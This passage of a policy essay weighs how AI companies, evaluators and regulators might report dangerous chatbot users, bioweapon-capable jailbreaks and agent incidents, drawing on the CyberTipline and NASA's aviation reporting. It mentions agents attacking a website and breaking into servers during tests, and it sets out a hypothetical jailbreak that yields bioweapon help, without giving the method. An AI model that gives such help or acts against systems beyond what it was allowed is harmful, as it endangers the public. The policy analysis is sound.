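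A duty could avoid some of this by covering only what companies already know, as the CyberTipline statute does. OpenAI had already read the Tumbler Ridge messages, so reporting them would have required no further monitoring. But companies could then avoid reports by monitoring less, as they can with the CyberTipline. Requiring them to monitor would bring back the privacy objection and, in the United States, the constitutional objection. Bill C-34 avoids the issue by not requiring companies to search for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

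People may also stop asking for help. Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting a relative is probably better off describing them to a chatbot that recommends a doctor than telling nobody. Owen and Hayes report that OpenAI gave a related reason for its restraint, saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people if police turned up unannounced. They see some merit in this concern but object to a company weighing it alone and in secret.

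There is little evidence on whether reporting users to the police deters others from confiding in chatbots. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed its referrals in August 2025, but their anger doesn't show how many stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Researchers could ask people what they would tell a chatbot before and after a widely reported arrest. A narrow, clearly explained threshold for reporting should deter fewer users than a vague one, because people who are merely upset could see that it does not apply to them.

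The last objection is that companies would report too much. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said reporting every suspicion was "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that even the present bill has such unclear duties and large penalties that companies would monitor more and tell the police more.

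That objection seems exaggerated for a bill that does not penalise a company for failing to make a referral. It would be strong against a real duty to refer backed by the same penalties. Companies already over-report to the CyberTipline to protect themselves, though the largest fine there is $1 million. For a company with C$20 billion in revenue, a 3% penalty would be C$600 million. A duty to report threats should have much smaller fines, and should punish a company for ignoring its own reviewers' conclusions rather than for misjudging a difficult case.

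### An expert panel for borderline cases

Van Dort proposes a tipline modelled on NCMEC's. Companies would have to report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and the tipline would consult independent experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. People with relevant training would then make the hardest decisions instead of companies.

The proposal has a clear advantage over the CyberTipline, which must make every company report available to the police. A panel that could close a case would spare many innocent people a police visit. It would also see cases from several companies and could learn from the outcomes, whereas each company now learns mostly from its own mistakes.

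Sending the panel everything an algorithm flags would be a mistake, though. Most of those conversations would be harmless, and the panel would hold a large collection of people's private thoughts. American courts have treated NCMEC as part of the government, and might well treat this tipline the same way. If they did, companies would need a new exception in the Stored Communications Act to send it anything outside an emergency.

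A narrower version looks more practical. Companies would keep reporting clear emergencies straight to the police and closing obviously harmless cases themselves. They would send the panel only the conversations their own reviewers could not agree on, withholding the user's name until the panel decided to act. The Tumbler Ridge messages were such a case, according to the Journal. If OpenAI sends the police about 200 cases a quarter, it might have several hundred more borderline ones, which a small full-time staff could handle. The panel could also refer a case to a mental health team instead of the police.

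Experts would still make mistakes. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not have resolved a case as unclear as Tumbler Ridge. The panel would be blamed for the next attacker it had decided not to report, and might become as defensive as any company. Publishing how many cases it reviewed, referred and closed would make such defensiveness easier to notice.

### Biological and cyber misuse

A user who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen or break into a company's network may be dangerous without ever mentioning a wish to hurt people. No clearinghouse like the CyberTipline exists for such cases, so companies largely decide for themselves whom to tell. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it might notify the police of egregious biological misuse. When Anthropic found in 2025 that a hacking group was using Claude for espionage, it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked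 with the authorities.

The existing laws fit biological misuse better than hacking. A plan to release a pathogen threatens lives, so the American emergency exception would permit a report if the danger were urgent, and Article 18 would require one where it applies. Neither rule covers a plan to steal a shop's customer records, because nobody's life is at risk, although a company may have other legal grounds for sharing what it knows. An attack that locks a hospital out of its records could fall under both rules because patients might die.

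A hacker's target is often easy to identify because its name or internet address may appear in the user's instructions to the model. The company can then warn the target directly, which may do more good than a police report about someone on another continent. With biological misuse, the company has no such target to warn, and it may struggle to tell which users are dangerous. A graduate student and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about culturing bacteria, and the company cannot see which of them works in a supervised laboratory. Companies also can't easily share what they know the way they share hashes of abuse images, because a list of the most dangerous questions would help attackers.

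A clearinghouse would help most when someone splits a project between several chatbots. One company might see questions about buying equipment and another might see questions about growing a microbe, and neither set would look alarming alone. NCMEC can link reports from different companies that share an email address. A biological equivalent would need scientists on staff and strict limits on what it kept, since many of the people named would be legitimate researchers. It could begin with users whom a company has already banned for biological misuse, rather than collecting every unusual question about bacteria.

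## Whether the same channels could work for AI: the argument premise by premise

There is a good case for adapting trusted flagging and mandatory reporting to AI. In both, the people who see a danger usually work for different organisations from the people who can end it, and the same is true of AI. Trusted flagger schemes show that a company can review expert warnings first and still make its own decisions. The CyberTipline shows that a legal duty can make companies hand over information only they have, and that one nonprofit can sort millions of reports and send them to police around the world. Congress added trafficking and enticement to the American reporting duty years after creating it, so lawmakers did not have to foresee everything at the start. The number of reports should also be easier to manage for AI, because so few companies train frontier models that a fairly broad duty would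 probably produce fewer reports in a year than the CyberTipline receives in a day.

The argument rests on five premises:

- The reporter can recognise the event.
- The report can carry what the recipient needs.
- The recipient has the skill, staff and power to act.
- The incentives produce neither a flood of reports nor silence.
- The channel can stay independent and keep dangerous details secret.

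### Recognising the event

A moderator who opens an abuse image can usually see what it is, and software can recognise further copies by their hash. A trusted flagger can compare a post with the law. A threatening chat is harder to judge because the words may be fiction, but the reviewer can still read them.

To recognise a dangerous capability, someone has to run an experiment. The tester chooses the questions, decides how much help to give the model, and judges whether a real person could use the answers. A test that finds nothing may prove little. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 200 attempts. The chance that a tester who tries 50 times sees nothing wrong is

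0.995^50 ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

A malicious user who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to get the answer.

Other AI events, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent entering a stranger's server, are much easier to recognise, so they make better triggers for a duty to report.

For capabilities, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests deciding before release what would count as an incident. The developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. The case might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any later event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one.

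This would make recognition easier, because staff could compare an event with a document rather than a vague idea of catastrophe. But almost any odd transcript weakens a safety claim slightly, so the rule would need to set a minimum degree of weakening. A developer could also write modest claims that are hard to weaken, so someone outside the company would have to approve the claims. With those changes, developers could recognise most of the events that matter, except those involving capabilities that nobody has thought to test.

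### What a report has to carry

The recipient of a good CyberTipline report or trusted flagger's notice can look at what the reporter saw. The recipient of a report about an AI user can do the same if the company includes both sides of the conversation.

Whoever receives a report about a model has to reproduce the failure. To do that, they need the exact version of the model, the instructions it was given, any tools it could use, and how many times it was tested and how many times it failed. The developer may have changed the model since the test. If the tester ran a downloaded copy at home, the developer has no logs to check.

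Sidhu and colleagues propose a useful form for first reports, which would ask only for what the sender can reasonably provide, such as the system, the type of harm, its approximate size and the suspected cause. The sender would mark entries as known, estimated or unknown, and the recipient would issue a number to link later reports to the first. Police officers who handle CyberTipline reports already find clearly marked guesses helpful, which is some evidence for this part of the design.

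*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, proposes leaving narrative text out of standard reports to protect privacy. Senders would instead choose from categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. The level of detail would depend on whether the report was for the public, for someone trying to reproduce the failure, or for a court.

Broad categories are useful for statistics, but a label like "biological misuse, severe" doesn't give an engineer enough detail to fix the failure. A report about a model therefore needs a short record that many people can read and a technical file that only a few can. The law could require the technical file whenever the sender has one. That would be a large improvement on SB 53, which a paragraph would satisfy. Better forms would meet most of the objection, but the technical files could also teach an attacker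 how to repeat the failure.

### A recipient with the power to act

A platform that accepts a notice can delete the post at once. The police can search a house and make an arrest, even if they have too few detectives to follow up every report. AI companies that report dangerous users can rely on the same police powers.

Reports about AI models often have no comparable body to go to. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its own findings. Of those jurisdictions, only the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

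Expertise is also expensive. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues contrast the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Amazon alone invested in Anthropic, and they think state governments are even worse off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. An AI office would deal with far fewer companies and should cost much less, but it would have to compete with those companies for staff.

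The California report proposes passing each AI report to an agency that already knows the subject. For example, a health department could assess a biological finding, and the office that received the report would need only enough expertise to know where to send it. This is a sensible way to find expertise, but a health department may have no authority to make a developer change its model.

Ortega would give a government agency the authority to examine the model and the developer's documents after an incident, and then to require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. The EU's AI Office already has some comparable powers, but legislators would have to create them in the United States.

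Even then, the remedies would be slower and less certain than deleting a post. Retraining takes time, and a filter that blocks dangerous questions about bacteria may also block legitimate ones from a hospital laboratory. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall it. Better forms and faster reports won't solve these problems, so the premise that the recipient has the power to act is the weakest of the five for reports about models.

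### Flooding and silence

The CyberTipline receives too many low-value reports while other cases go unreported, and a reporting duty on AI developers could create the same problems. Heavy fines could lead developers to file thousands of trivial reports, as banks do in Takáts's model, or to run fewer tests so that they find less to report.

A company's failure to look for problems or report them is more dangerous with AI than with abuse images. If a platform doesn't scan for abuse images, a user or a hotline may still find them. But a developer's own test may be the only way for anyone to learn of a dangerous capability before a criminal does.

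Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They argue that broad or ambiguous duties tend to either discourage reporting or overwhelm the system with poor data. Their two-tier approach should prevent most of that overload, but companies cannot report severe events they never discovered.

The California report notes that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. According to the report, results should be better where the reporter also wants the problem solved, or where the law protects those who report. It also suggests exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. That would reward testing, but it would delay warnings about whatever the tests missed. It would be safer to set minimum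 tests and treat developers leniently when they promptly report what they find.

Regulators could also discourage reporting by counting reports badly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a more harmful system can be hard to distinguish from a more widely used one, and recommends estimating use and harm separately. An agency that ranked developers by incident count alone would penalize them for having more users and for reporting honestly.

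### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976 to fill that gap.

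Anyone may report a hazard or a mistake to NASA, which does not tell the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who reported ordinary errors. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does not, NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved and returns a stamped slip to the reporter as proof. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards after removing the names.

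The immunity is narrower than people sometimes assume. The FAA cannot use the report against a pilot, but it can act if it learns of the mistake from another source. It may then record a violation, and it waives the fine or suspension only if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
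- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

Pilots often file reports to get this waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. The waiver is a better-designed incentive than curl's cash rewards because it helps only people who may have broken a rule, so no one gains by inventing a hazard.

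NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of flight, and to the origins of collision-warning systems. NASA is describing its own programme, and it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts may still help researchers, who can search a public database of selected reports.

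A warning achieves little if nobody acts on it. For example, on 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists six systems that collected reports of safety problems, including NASA's. They held an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near that airport, but the organisations that needed the data had limited awareness of it.

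Price told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, that the FAA had mostly reviewed the close calls one at a time to see whether anybody had broken a rule, so "the pattern was missed" (Washington Examiner, *NTSB*). Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. The board found that the FAA had neither analysed the available data sufficiently nor acted in time (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

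The crash shows that somebody must be responsible for reading all the confidential reports together. Confidential reporting still has value, since the reports described many of the conditions that led to the crash. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters. Warnings about AI already go to state offices, the EU's AI Office, developers, evaluators and volunteer databases, so they could easily end up just as scattered. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says reporting in American healthcare is similarly fragmented and inconsistent. It recommends a common framework for AI and suggests a board to investigate significant incidents.

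### Why AI companies may share less than airlines

An AI developer that explains how a model gained an unexpected ability may help a competitor build its next product, whereas an airline that warns its rivals about a confusing instruction gives away nothing it sells. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that concern about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's published assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster, which suggests that the concern is real.

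Anonymity would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of a great many, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about thousands of agents attacking a website during a test.

The comparison still has some value even though developers are rivals, because they share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring harsh regulation on all of them. The California report argues that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies can give more sensitive information to the government if the government keeps it secure. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the AI Act, and the European example does show that a duty to report is compatible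 with lenient treatment.

*Beyond Training* (2026) also draws on aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be kept separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

A confidential scheme would suit an AI company's employees better than the company itself. An engineer who saw a near miss would gain some protection, and the scheme could remove commercial details before passing on the lesson. It would be the wrong channel for reporting that a model had broken into a stranger's servers and done damage. The equivalent in aviation would be an accident, which the immunity would not cover.

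### Independence and dangerous details

Trusted flaggers and AI evaluators have similar problems of independence, since a flagger may depend on a ministry for money and an evaluator may depend on a developer for access. Some safeguards transfer easily to AI. For example, the objection to Frontex, that nobody should both send priority notices and seek removal orders, would apply equally to a security agency that wanted priority for its warnings about AI.

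NASA does not let the people who run its aviation reporting system hold jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. It employs retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. An AI scheme could ban its staff from working for developers or owning their shares, but it would struggle to recruit because the field is too young to have many retired experts. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. An office that had approved a developer's safety claims might not want to hear that they were wrong. This is another reason to have a different body receive the reports.

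The biggest difference between AI and illegal content is secrecy. A flagged post is usually public already. Abuse images must stay secret, but hashes are enough to block known copies. With AI, a defender may need to understand a dangerous method to block it.

Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which must be shared so that others can learn from them, from security weaknesses and perhaps misuse, where sharing details carries risks. The California report proposes publishing general information about a risk, especially one already demonstrated in other models, and disclosing specific weaknesses first to those who can fix them. It also warns that relying on obscurity will not keep AI secure.

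*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) applies this approach to dangerous capabilities. Anyone who found one would report it to a coordinator, who would pass the report to defenders such as developers and government agencies. The defenders would get as much time as possible to respond before the public found out.

Software companies can often fix a flaw before the details are published, but a biological weakness may have no fix for years, so the secrecy could last indefinitely. Each additional defender who is given the information could also leak it. For the most dangerous findings, the coordinator should probably keep the method secret permanently and publish only the date, the type of risk, the developer's response and how long it took.

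Long secrecy makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders who cannot read the reports cannot tell whether the coordinator is protecting the public or sparing a company embarrassment. An inspector with access to every file could check this and publish the results, much as an auditor could check which cases a hotline ignores. That would answer much of the objection, although the public would then have to trust the inspector.

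### What recent proposals would build

Several proposals from 2025 combine parts of the older channels. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to create a voluntary national reporting hub. The other proposals would make at least some reports compulsory.

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | What follows |
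|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Frontier developers, within 24 hours | Events that weaken a safety claim about a released model | An agency contains the incident, investigates and can require changes |
| Robusto | Volunteers | AI failures and harms | Policymakers receive better data |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Developers by law, users by choice | At first, a tightly defined set of harms | Expert agencies receive the reports and may share anonymised findings |
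| Gailmard and colleagues | Some by law, others by choice | Severe events by law, lesser harms by choice | Regulators learn about risks and adapt their rules |

The main disagreement is over how broad the duty should be. The California report recommends starting with narrow criteria and letting the agency widen them later, because over-inclusive systems in other fields have buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. SB 53 likewise combines a narrow duty with a public portal. But an agency that receives three reports a year learns little about which criteria to add. Voluntary reports could fill part of that gap if people submit them.

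Ortega's trigger is much broader, but it covers fewer companies and only extreme threats, so it should not produce more reports than can be handled. More seriously, it applies only after public release, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began in a closed test. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write safety cases covering internal use too, and the events of 2026 are a good reason to require them to.

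In their research agenda, Sidhu and colleagues ask what reports are for, and the proposals differ on this. A voluntary hub would collect evidence for future policy, while Ortega's agency would be closer to an emergency service. A single reporting form will not serve both well, because an emergency service needs a few facts within hours, while researchers need many comparable facts but can wait for them. Sidhu and colleagues also note that little work exists on helping members of the public report incidents, for example when they lack technical knowledge. All these designs rely mainly on experience from other industries, and nobody has yet tested them on AI.

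### One biological finding by three routes

Suppose a biologist at a small nonprofit tests a released chatbot through an ordinary paid account. She finds a way of wording her questions that, in six of 50 attempts, gets the model to give serious help with making a biological weapon, including correcting mistakes that would stop most beginners. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused this weakness.

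She cannot use the existing trusted flagger route, because a chatbot's private answer is not illegal content on a platform. If a new law gave her nonprofit a similar status for AI, the developer's staff would have to read her notice promptly. A cooperative developer might block the wording within days, which is faster than any government is likely to act.

The notice would stall if the developer disagreed with her. The developer could say that it had updated the model and could no longer reproduce the answers, or that the same help was available in a textbook. She could not require it to do more than that, and it would not have to warn its competitors, whose models might respond to the same wording.

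The developer would have to file any mandated report, so she would need to tell the company first. Under SB 53 the company would then have nothing to report, because no harm has occurred. In Europe it might have to update the risk report it sends the AI Office.

A broader law could require a report whenever a developer learns that its model gives such help. The report could stall inside the company while staff debated whether the help was serious. Ortega's rule would shorten that debate if the developer had claimed before release that the model could not help beginners in this way. In California, the report would next go to the state's emergency office, which would need to find biologists and cannot order changes to the model.

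The confidential scheme would help her less than it would help an employee of the developer who had seen the same result. Unlike a pilot, she has no licence to lose. She mainly worries that the company will close her account or threaten legal action for breaking its terms of service, and the scheme could protect her from that only if legislators gave it the power. An employee would have a career to protect, but perhaps five people had seen the test, so removing the employee's name from the report might not hide who made it.

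The scheme would then have to decide whether to name the model when it passed on a warning. Nobody could fix the model without knowing which one it was, but a developer that saw the name would know the warning was about its product and might guess the source. Like NASA, the scheme could alert those in authority but could not make them act.

The finding would get furthest if she could send it to a clearinghouse that employs biologists. They could repeat the test, share the method with the developer and any other developers whose models had the same weakness, and set a deadline for a reply. If the reply was inadequate, a regulator could restrict the model. The EU already has part of this system, since its scientific panel can alert the AI Office, but she would first have to persuade the panel to take up her case.

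If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, the clearinghouse could no longer recall it, but could still tell companies that make synthetic DNA which orders to check more closely.
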